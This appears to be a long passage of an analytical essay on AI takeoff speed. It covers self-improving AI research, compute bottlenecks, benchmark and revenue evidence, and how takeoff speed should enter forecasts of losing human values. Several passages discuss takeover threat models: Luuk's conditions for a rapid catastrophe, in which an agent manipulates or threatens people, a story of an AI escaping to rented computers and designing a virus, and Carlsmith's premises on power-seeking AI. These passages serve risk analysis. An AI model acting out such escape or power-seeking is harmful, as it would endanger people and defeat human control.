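Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, then nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now.

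If the model continued in the same way, it would fit infinitely many doublings into about 19 months. That can't happen, because some problems have to be solved before others and hardware speed is limited. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The evidence for r above 1 is also fairly weak. The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values below 1, where progress slows down. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which is a rough guide to work inside companies. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, and if some of the progress they credited to software came from larger computers, r is lower than they thought. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's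 main training, and including these could raise r.

The length of the first doubling is also uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how quickly AI software is improving, and several fall between threefold and tenfold a year. If the rate is threefold, the first doubling would take 7.6 months and all nine would take 29 months instead of 17. If it is tenfold, all nine would take 14 months.

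### Will computing power or experiments set the pace?

Automated researchers could have plenty of ideas and too few computers to test them on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily extra thinking can replace computing power in AI research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. As an illustration, suppose a company gets 100 times as much thinking but no more computing power, and that the two were equally important to begin with. Its research would go about 30 times as fast if σ were 2, twice as fast if σ were 0.5, and no faster if σ were 0.

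In Whitfill and Wu's main model, thinking can easily replace computing power, and an intelligence explosion looks possible. In their other model, experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. The estimated elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power (σ) is then near 0, so no amount of extra thinking would produce an explosion without more computers. Whitfill and Wu had little data on wages and computing power, and they and their coauthors in Cunningham et al. call the findings inconclusive.

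The speed of the transition depends heavily on whether small experiments can show what will work in large systems. Researchers already make some useful predictions from very small experiments, and automated researchers might make better ones. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but if companies use the same gain to train more powerful systems, the experiments have to grow too, and compute can still limit progress.

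Tasks that only people can do could also slow AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software that lets a company run more AI researchers from software that can do more kinds of task. In its model, the tasks depend on one another, so a million copies of an AI that can't choose promising experiments are of limited use until a person chooses them. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over those shortages.

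Uneven progress could make an acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose computation is split between two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two use the same amount of computation at first, cutting one to zero only doubles the system's overall efficiency. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

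Delays can slow a takeoff even if returns are high. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates reinvested intelligence with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. Without the delay, the same returns would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The arithmetic applies to any process that feeds on its own output, though Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that AI resembles uranium.

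For AI, the most important delay is probably the training run, which can take three months or more at the largest developers. If every doubling in the earlier example needed a new three-month run, ten doublings would take at least 30 months, whatever the value of r. Developers could avoid some of this delay by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to train faster. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

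### A sudden jump from a new kind of AI

These models assume that future progress will resemble the progress researchers have already measured. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagrees in "Foom and Doom", a two-part essay from 2025. He expects that language models will not reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the human brain, will. People invented language, mathematics and spacecraft without examples to copy, and with much the same brains throughout. Byrnes takes this as a sign that a fairly simple way of learning can produce very advanced abilities.

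Nobody knows how to build such an AI. But Byrnes thinks that once one does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence might take no more than about 30 person-years of research, which a team of 60 could do in six months. The AI might also need only about one computer chip to match a person, in which case a shortage of computing power would hardly slow it down.

This route to a fast takeoff doesn't depend on AI improving itself, so low estimates of r don't count against it. It would also make tests of today's models less useful. A smooth trend in language models is little help in predicting when a different design will overtake them, and an AI that hadn't learned by imitating human writing might not pick up human values.

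Yudkowsky makes a related argument from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take our ancestors ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so perhaps large gains in intelligence don't become drastically harder to find. He calls this version "incredibly oversimplified." An AI company is also short of time and test subjects, which evolution was not.

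The usual reply to Byrnes is that a weaker version of the new design would come first. Companies would combine it with language models and run it on huge computer clusters long before anyone could run a superintelligence on one chip. AI that automated much of AI research might therefore appear a year or more earlier and give people some warning. But some people think alignment needs much longer than a year.

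### From superintelligence to changes in the world

An AI could become superintelligent in months and still take years to change much outside its data center. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She imagines that AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields by 2028:

- On a fast view, AI improves its own software until it is far beyond human ability, which takes months. It then produces technology that would have taken people centuries, in months, weeks or even days.
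- On a slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and computers before its progress explodes. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years.
- Many people who worry less about AI expect it to speed up research modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

Cotra's slow view is much faster than Bostrom's slow takeoff, and it would not leave people decades to correct an AI's values.

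Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, lists conditions that together would be enough for a rapid catastrophe. By rapid he means a few minutes to a couple of weeks:

- A superintelligent agent exists.
- It already knows what it needs to know, or can find out quickly.
- It can quickly turn that knowledge into control over enough of the world.
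- Its knowledge and control are together enough to cause a catastrophe.
- It misuses them quickly.

The second condition may fail if the agent needs physical tests. To develop a new material or organism, it would have to wait for experiments that faster thinking can't speed up, such as growing cells. The delay matters less if the agent already knows enough, or if everything it needs is digital. It could also get people to do physical work by hiring, tricking or threatening them, but it would depend on human power stations and factories until it could run its own.

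Together, the conditions are sufficient for a rapid catastrophe. Removing one would block that route but wouldn't make people safe, because an AI with the wrong values could wait for its laboratory results.

### What the measurements show

The most widely quoted measure of speed is METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time. The horizon doubled about every 7 months at first and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024, though other readings from 2026 give about 4 months. Chan and colleagues say that if the recent trend continues, AI systems would be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028.

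Small differences in the doubling time change that forecast a lot. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours. The table projects that figure 27 months forward.

| Doubling time | Time horizon in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | About 8,200 hours, or 4 years of full-time work |
| 4 months | About 1,700 hours, or 10 months of full-time work |
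| 7 months | About 230 hours, or 6 weeks of full-time work |

METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. So the test became least reliable just as systems became capable enough for an acceleration to matter. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. And a system that does well on tests with clear answers may be much less useful in ordinary research.

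The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. From 2024 through September 2026, though, the rate of increase stayed fairly steady. If AI was already speeding up its own development, the effect was too small to noticeably change that rate, or the index doesn't capture it well.

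The companies' own figures look more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025. Anthropic later said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year, but its own models did the rating. Code is also only part of research, and a company can produce far more of it without a matching increase in discoveries.

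An OpenAI chart shows that its typical researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August (Willison, 2026). Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably wouldn't spend that much on useless agents, but spending doesn't measure research output. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

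AI models did less well on a test of research output. METR used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Together, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed very roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, much of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models, starting from the March 2026 record with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions.

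The starting point may explain some of this, since people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes the low-hanging ones. Sending such robots into a new orchard produces a large harvest at once, but that harvest is a poor guide to how fast they will pick once only the high branches are left.

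Cunningham, Althoff and their co-authors ask whether AI research is already close to accelerating by itself, as better models speed up the research that produces better models. They calculate that this loop can sustain an acceleration without extra staff or computers if a one-point rise on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the real figure has been about 9%, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. If the index rises 15 points a year, productivity grows about 3.6-fold over the year at 9% a point, compared with about 8-fold at 15%.

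A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9%, its strength is about 0.6 of the threshold. Each gain leads to another 0.6 of a gain, which leads to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5. If the loop stayed at that strength, growth in staff and computing power would eventually produce software progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop.

This estimate is compatible with r being above 1, because r describes research that AI does entirely, while the 9% comes from research that people still partly do. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence for either claim. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview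 made them roughly 4 times as productive.

Even a real acceleration might be narrow. AI could become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check the result in minutes, without improving as quickly at diplomacy or biology. That would delay superintelligence. It could also leave developers with AI that redesigned itself quickly but was poor at judging what people would want from the new design.

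### What nobody has measured

AI companies have most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, and only uncertain figures for how much computing power has gone into training since 2024. Both amounts affect how strong the feedback is. A company could test whether computing power would limit AI development by randomly varying the staff and computing power its research teams receive, then comparing their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

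Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation, or on how much long training runs would slow a takeoff. Both may be hard to measure in advance, because researchers might not find a way around a delay until it becomes the main thing holding them up.

The number of doublings between a human-level AI researcher and a superintelligence is also unknown. In the example with r at 1.2 and no jump at the start, five doublings would take about 17 months, and twenty would take about 45.

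## How should takeoff speed enter a probability estimate?

Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last, so anyone estimating the chance of value loss has to consider each speed and average the results. With only two speeds, the average is:

P(loss) = P(fast) × P(loss if fast) + P(slow) × P(loss if slow)

The two "if" terms are conditional probabilities. P(loss if fast), for example, is the chance of loss on the assumption that takeoff is fast. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and puts the chance of loss at 70% if takeoff is fast and 40% if it is slow. Her total is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 49%. If new evidence raises her P(fast) to 50%, her total becomes 55%. (Her numbers here and below are illustrative.)

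Her P(fast) rose by 20 points and her total by only six. The reason is easier to see with the formula in another form:

P(loss) = P(loss if slow) + P(fast) × (P(loss if fast) − P(loss if slow))

A change in P(fast) therefore changes the total by the shift times the gap between the two conditional estimates. Here that is 0.2 × 0.3, or six percentage points. However much she changes her mind about speed, her total stays between 40% and 70%. If the gap were zero, speed wouldn't affect her total. If she agreed with Sarma that a fast takeoff is less disruptive, and was confident that the first systems would have the right values, the gap would be negative and evidence for a fast takeoff would lower her total.

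Someone who reads a story in which an AI becomes superintelligent over a weekend might conclude that loss is 70% likely. That is an estimate of P(loss if fast), and it would be a mistake to use it as the overall probability without averaging over speeds. It would also be a mistake to multiply the 70% by the 30% chance of a fast takeoff and stop at 21%, because that treats a slow takeoff as perfectly safe. People may do this because of the objection that fragility applies in full only to a hard takeoff, but even if the objection is right, some of the danger could remain in a slow one.

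The formula also assumes that a takeoff will happen. If there is a 20% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, the 49% applies only to the other 80% of cases and contributes about 39 percentage points to the total. The forecaster would then have to add the chance of losing human values some other way.

### Where does fast end and slow begin?

"Fast" has to mean the same thing in every term of the estimate. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, which is close to the forecaster's 30%. But a takeoff could be fast by his economic test and still last several years. Someone who combined his one in three with a chance of loss estimated for a takeoff of a few days would be mixing two different events.

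Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) shows how much the probability of a fast takeoff can depend on where the line between fast and slow is drawn. If training human-level AI took only a hundred-thousandth of the computation in his middle estimate, Davidson would give about a 40% chance to a takeoff of less than a year, 70% to less than three years and 90% to less than ten. P(fast) is therefore 40% with the line at one year and 70% with the line at three. If the forecaster kept her conditional estimates at 70% for a fast takeoff and 40% for a slow one, moving the line from one year to three would by itself raise her total from 52% to 61%.

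Her mistake would be to move the line without revising the conditional estimates. A takeoff of two years is slow with the first line and fast with the second, so moving it from one group to the other changes what both groups are like. She can avoid the problem by estimating the chance of loss for each length separately:

| Length of takeoff | Davidson's probability | Chance of loss (illustrative) |
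|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 40% | 70% |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | 55% |
| 3 to 10 years | 20% | 45% |
| Over 10 years | 10% | 40% |

The total is 57.5%, and it stays the same whether she draws the line between fast and slow takeoffs at one year or three. With a one-year line, the chance of loss is 70% for fast takeoffs and 49% for slow ones. With a three-year line, the figures are 64% and 43%. Using several takeoff lengths is especially sensible because the most likely range, several months to a few years, falls on both sides of the usual line.

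Davidson's figures also cover an earlier period than the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. His takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and ends when it can do all of them. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. Using his 40% as the chance of a fast transition from human level to superintelligence would therefore understate the chance he gives it.

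### Which term does an argument change?

Each kind of argument about value loss applies to a particular part of the formula. The table starts from the forecaster's 49% and changes one thing at a time.

| Argument | Illustrative change | New total |
|---|---|---|
| AI research strongly speeds itself up | P(fast) rises from 30% to 50% | 55% |
| AI systems can check one another quickly enough | P(loss if fast) falls from 70% to 60% | 46% |
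| Decades of competition wear values away | P(loss if slow) rises from 40% to 50% | 56% |
| Losing one part of human values ruins a future | Both conditional estimates rise by 10 points | 59% |

A ten-point change in P(loss if slow) changes the total by seven points, while the same change in P(loss if fast) changes it by only three, because she thinks a slow takeoff is more likely. She should probably spend more time on how a slow takeoff could go wrong, even if a fast one is more frightening.

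Good results from tests of today's language models may not lower both conditional estimates equally. If Byrnes is right, a fast takeoff would probably come from a different kind of AI, and the tests would provide little evidence about that. The results would then mainly lower P(loss if slow), which could widen the gap between the two estimates and make speed matter more.

### Counting an argument twice

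An argument that AI will improve itself very quickly raises P(fast). It is not by itself a reason to raise P(loss if fast), because that probability already assumes a fast takeoff. Raising both makes sense only if the argument shows something more, such as that fast takeoffs would tend to last days instead of months.

The forecaster can also count a doubt twice. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that human values are fragile, and she already took this into account when she settled on 70% for loss in a fast takeoff. Multiplying 70% by 60% to get 42% would apply the same discount again. She could keep the two questions separate by estimating the chance of loss in a fast takeoff at 90% if values are fragile and 40% if they aren't. The weighted average is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%, which matches her original estimate.

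Repetition causes a similar problem. Ten essays that all rely on Yudkowsky's three minds contain roughly one argument, so a reader who raises her estimate after each essay will end up with an estimate that is too high.

### Causes that affect both speed and loss

Speed is also correlated with other things that make loss more likely, most clearly one project's lead over the rest. A long lead makes a fast takeoff more likely if the leader can use its AI to pull further ahead before anyone can respond. It also makes the leader's mistakes harder to correct at any speed. The table divides 100 possible futures by speed and by whether one project is far ahead.

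| Kind of future | Number out of 100 (illustrative) | Chance of loss (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, one project far ahead | 24 | 75% |
| Fast, no project far ahead | 6 | 50% |
| Slow, one project far ahead | 14 | 60% |
| Slow, no project far ahead | 56 | 35% |

These numbers produce the same estimates as before: 30% for a fast takeoff, 70% for loss if it is fast, 40% for loss if it is slow, and 49% for loss overall. But whether or not one project is far ahead, loss is only 15 points more likely in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. The other 15 points of the 30-point gap arise because one project is far ahead in 80% of the fast futures, compared with 20% of the slow ones.

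Suppose the forecaster learns that one project has pulled far ahead. Of the 38 futures that remain, 24 are fast, so P(fast) rises to 63%. If she puts 63% into the original formula and changes nothing else, she gets a 59% probability of loss. The table gives 69%, because the lead also makes loss more likely at both speeds.

She could also overcorrect. A lead adds 25 points to the chance of loss at either speed, so she might raise P(loss if fast) from 70% to 95%. The right figure is 75%, because her 70% already includes the effect of a lead in most fast futures.

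The same table shows why finding out that takeoff will be slow is different from making it slow. If she found out, her estimate would fall to 40%, partly because a slow takeoff is also evidence against a long lead. If governments instead slowed every takeoff that would have been fast, without changing who was ahead, the chance of loss would fall by 15 points in 30 of the 100 futures, bringing her total to 44.5%. On these numbers, using the 30-point gap to estimate the benefit of a slowdown would overstate it by a factor of two.

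The computing power needed for human-level AI is another shared cause. On Davidson's figures, a lower requirement makes a fast takeoff more likely. A lower requirement would probably also bring AI sooner, leaving less time for alignment research, which raises the chance of loss at any takeoff speed. But more projects could afford to build such an AI, which might make it less likely that one project gains a long lead. I see no way to tell from the requirement alone which effect is larger.

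### An update from AI revenue

AI revenue is one piece of evidence about P(fast). In a 2023 comment in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Paul Christiano proposed comparing the slow and fast views by how much AI earns before economic growth becomes explosive. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. The fast view is compatible with almost any smaller figure, and he suggested a range from $10 million a year, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion.

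That range contains six tenfold steps. If a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin during each step, a third of fast takeoffs should begin in the first two steps, before revenue reaches $1 billion. The chance of passing $1 billion without explosive growth is therefore two-thirds under the fast view and 100% under the slow view, so passing it this way favors a slow takeoff by 3 to 2. At $100 billion, four of the six steps are over and a third of fast takeoffs remain, so the evidence favors a slow takeoff by 3 to 1.

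The forecaster's 30% chance of a fast takeoff means odds of 7 to 3 in favor of slow. The evidence at $100 billion triples those odds to 7 to 1. Her P(fast) falls to about 13%, and her total chance of loss falls from 49% to about 44%.

Christiano guessed that revenue from large general systems would be around $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later, if not sooner. It grew much faster. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic, a combined annual rate of about $108 billion.

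Companies also publish annualized figures, which project recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The two figures total about $131 billion.

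None of these figures is very reliable. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion a year, but the company's finance chief later said that it had ended that month close to $50 billion. The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, and the totals leave out every other AI developer. Christiano warns that revenue depends on which transactions happen between firms rather than within one, and suggests that cost might be a better measure.

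For this calculation, though, the uncertainty hardly matters. The evidence favors a slow takeoff by about 3.1 to 1 if revenue is $108 billion and by 3.2 to 1 if it is $131 billion. Even $300 billion would give only about 3.9 to 1. The result depends much more on where a fast takeoff could begin:

| Revenue at which a fast takeoff could begin | Evidence for slow at $100 billion | P(fast), starting from 30% |
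|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3 to 1 | 13% |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.3 to 1 | 16% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2 to 1 | 18% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | None | 30% |

Christiano offered the second range as a more generous alternative. The third fits Byrnes's reply that it should have been obvious that ordinary AI could earn $1 billion, so passing that mark is no evidence against a fast takeoff. Byrnes's example was translation, which was supposedly a $60 billion industry by itself and which computers had been doing some of, badly, since the 1990s. Christiano answered that it hadn't been obvious that a system trained to imitate people could handle customer support or write useful code.

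Byrnes mainly objects that his view implies nothing about revenue. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, so he thinks the revenue of language models is irrelevant, much as one can't predict how quickly tritium decays from the law of conservation of energy. Christiano replied that if language models transformed the world first, that would be a slow takeoff. Anyone who expects a fast one must therefore expect language models' revenue to level off somewhere. That seems right, but it doesn't justify spreading probability evenly over the possible levels. Someone who expects revenue to level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, as in the last row, has no reason to change her mind yet.

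Another complaint is that, under this method, revenue can never count in favor of a fast takeoff. Christiano accepts this. If one person predicts that something will happen at the end of the year and another says it could happen on any day, each uneventful day makes the second person a little less likely to be right.

The calculation also leaves out dates. If revenue tripled every year from $108 billion, which is roughly how fast OpenAI's has been growing, it would pass $10 trillion in about four years. If superintelligence arrives sooner, the takeoff will probably count as fast by Christiano's economic test, even though revenue passed $100 billion first. The test concerns what happens before explosive growth, so it is weak evidence about how long the takeoff itself will last, which could be six weeks even after a decade of booming sales.

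The forecaster should update only on evidence that her estimate doesn't already reflect. If she settled on 30% in late 2026, after reading about these revenues, she has presumably allowed for them and shouldn't update again. If her 30% dates from 2023, when revenue was about $1 billion, only the part of the update since then applies. That part is 2 to 1, which lowers her estimate to about 18%.

Rapid revenue growth may affect the other terms too. Christiano said that progress in deep learning had doubled his estimate of the chance that scaling it up would soon transform the world, from 25% to 50%. If AI is coming sooner, people have less time to learn how to align it. Adding a little over five percentage points to each conditional estimate would cancel the benefit of lowering P(fast) from 30% to 13%.

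### When only part of the value is lost

So far, we have assumed that a future either loses human values or keeps them. Many futures would keep only some of them, so a single probability of loss can be misleading. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 30% chance of keeping 90% of the future's possible value and otherwise keeps none, while a slow takeoff always keeps 40%. The last two columns of the table average over both speeds.

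| Measure | Fast | Slow | If P(fast) is 30% | If P(fast) is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value kept | 27% | 40% | 36% | 34% |
| Chance of keeping over half | 30% | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Chance of keeping over a quarter | 30% | 100% | 79% | 65% |

A slow takeoff preserves more of human values on average, but only a fast one has any chance of preserving more than half. If "loss" means preserving half or less, raising the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50% lowers the chance of loss from 91% to 85%. If it means preserving a quarter or less, the same change raises the chance of loss from 21% to 35%. Two people who agree on the probability of every outcome could therefore still disagree about whether a fast takeoff makes loss more likely, because they chose different cutoffs.

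The average needs no cutoff, and it is the right figure to compare if we measure value on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale. On that scale, the slow takeoff in the example is better, and the fast one would match it only if its chance of keeping 90% rose from 30% to about 44%.

These percentages are shares of a future's worth. If they instead described how strongly each of ten parts of human values survives, and a future's worth were the product of all ten, the 90% would become about 35% of the best future's worth and the 40% about 0.01%. The fast takeoff would then have the higher average after all, at about 10%, and neither speed would ever keep more than half of the best future's worth.

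## How far can intuitive estimates of value loss be trusted?

The forecaster's total is only as reliable as her guesses. She has never seen a superintelligence arrive, so her estimates of a 70% chance of loss in a fast takeoff and 40% in a slow one partly reflect how easily she can picture each. Experiments on similar guesses suggest that both numbers could change if someone described the same takeoffs to her differently.

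### Vivid stories

A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. In experiments reported in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of events in the next year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

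At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, did worse on similar questions. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

Each person saw only one version, so nobody knowingly ranked the longer story above the shorter one. The first group may not have thought of Poland, which would be a failure of imagination rather than a logical error. Either way, an estimate of the chance of value loss still depends on what the question mentions.

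In a typical story of a fast takeoff, an AI rewrites itself over a weekend, escapes to rented computers, designs a virus and kills everyone by Friday. Each extra step makes the story less likely but easier to follow. Value loss in a slow takeoff is harder to tell as a story, because it could happen in many ways and none of them stands out.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios will think a chain of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a plan with five steps that are each 87% likely succeeds about half the time. A machine with 20 parts that each have a 3.4% chance of breaking also fails about half the time, though every part looks reliable. The forecaster may therefore have set her 70% too high and her 40% too low.

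Intuitive estimates are more consistent when people count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it a higher figure. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% did when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster could imagine 100 futures, decide how many end in value loss, and then ask how many of those had a fast takeoff.

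### Long lists

Lists can raise an estimate even without a story. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually gets a higher probability. People judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

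Tversky and Koehler tested whether estimates add up to more than 100% only because people take a list as a hint that the items on it are common. They had each person take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have exactly that many children. People had no reason to take their own phone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

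This matters for slow takeoffs because writers usually list the dangers. Suppose the forecaster lists eight ways to lose human values slowly, such as careless agents outgrowing careful ones or people editing their own desires, and gives each a 10% chance (illustrative numbers). Adding them gives 80%, twice her original estimate. But several could happen in the same future, so the sum counts some futures more than once. If the eight were independent, the chance of at least one would be 57%. If they could happen only in the 30% of slow takeoffs where governments fail to restrain competition, that chance couldn't exceed 30%.

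Listing ways for values to survive would lower an estimate of value loss, since Tversky and Koehler found that spelling out the alternative lowers an estimate. Someone making the estimate should spend as long on that list as on the list of ways values could be lost. Spelling out an outcome can also make it seem less likely if the examples are unlikely ones. In later experiments, students gave a higher chance to death from a natural cause than to the same event with a few unlikely natural causes spelled out. Someone could similarly make slow value loss sound silly by naming only its strangest forms.

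### Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

Breaking a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities guards against being persuaded by its detail. Carlsmith did this for outcomes by 2070 in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically in the world becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
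| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Avoiding AI that seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that merely looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

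Yudkowsky thinks that estimates of this kind tend to be too low, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall, and Trump won. His win alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his chance at the sixth should be higher than 50%.

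Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each of six steps toward disaster is 95% likely, and if it isn't, each is 50% likely. The first step then has a 72.5% chance. A forecaster who uses 72.5% for every step gets a 15% chance that all six happen, but the correct figure is 38%, because each step that happens is evidence that alignment is hard. Once the first five have happened, the sixth has a 93% chance.

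People also dislike giving very high probabilities. If six steps are each really 98% likely, the whole chain is 89% likely, but someone who cautiously writes 85% for each step gets 38%. Carlsmith's numbers are already conditional on the earlier steps, so the fallacy isn't built into his method, and a critic has to argue that he didn't raise them enough.

Soares objects on different grounds, arguing that disaster can come by many separate paths, while a good outcome needs many things to go right. A single chain of conditions covers only one path. Suppose Carlsmith's 5% were right for one path and there were five such paths. If they were independent, the total chance of disaster would be about 23%. If they all needed the same condition, such as AI systems that nobody can correct, but were otherwise independent, and that condition had a 20% chance, the total would be about 15%. Adding more paths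 that need the same condition could not raise it above 20%. Soares's objection is therefore strongest when the paths have little in common.

The same mistake can exaggerate risk. If a good future needs ten things to go right and each has an 80% chance, multiplying gives an 11% chance of success. But a society that has handled the first nine well is probably competent enough to handle the tenth. Accepting both the 5% chance of disaster and the 11% chance of success leaves 84% for futures that are neither. If those are the only two possible outcomes, at least one of the estimates is much too low, so calculating both is a quick way to detect the error.

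The case for expecting a fast takeoff to lose human values can be tested like this too. It depends on five premises plus the fragility of value. If each of these six claims is given an illustrative probability of 80%, the product is 26%, far below the forecaster's 70%. She could still be right if some of the claims make others more likely, or if values could be lost even when one of the premises is false. For example, several competing AI systems with bad values might do as much damage as one. But she should be able to say which of these explanations she is relying on.

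### From "possible" to "inevitable"

During the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Phil Goetz, a regular commenter, complained that whenever he and others said other outcomes were possible, Yudkowsky replied that a fast takeoff was possible, in a way that implied it was inevitable. Goetz also suggested that progress up to the first genius-level AI might happen at a human pace. Yudkowsky answered that progress must eventually become much faster, which is compatible with Goetz's suggestion.

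Goetz allowed that Yudkowsky might have been writing mainly for Hanson, who, as far as Goetz could recall, had never given a fast takeoff more than a 5% chance. That would be a fair use of the arguments, because showing that something could happen is a good reason for someone who had dismissed it to raise their estimate from, say, 1% to 10%. Raising it from 10% to 90% requires showing that the alternatives are unlikely.

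Yudkowsky argued that a slow, steady takeoff would need an unlikely coincidence. Goetz replied that someone who says nobody can calculate the path of a takeoff can't also say that it might last an hour or a day but not six months. Goetz seems right about the exact length, but an argument could rule out a very slow takeoff without settling how long a fast one would last. That argument would need some estimate of how quickly returns diminish.

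He also gave an example of the harm overconfidence could do. Suppose a fast takeoff is 90% likely and a slow one 10%. A plan has a 1% chance of making the fast one survivable, but would kill people in the slow one, which they would otherwise survive. The plan saves people in 0.9% of futures and kills them in 10%. Even someone who is nearly sure of a fast takeoff should therefore check what a plan would do in a slow one.

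### What researchers say when asked

Asking many people cancels out some individual errors, but not the ones they share. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the latest survey, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024.

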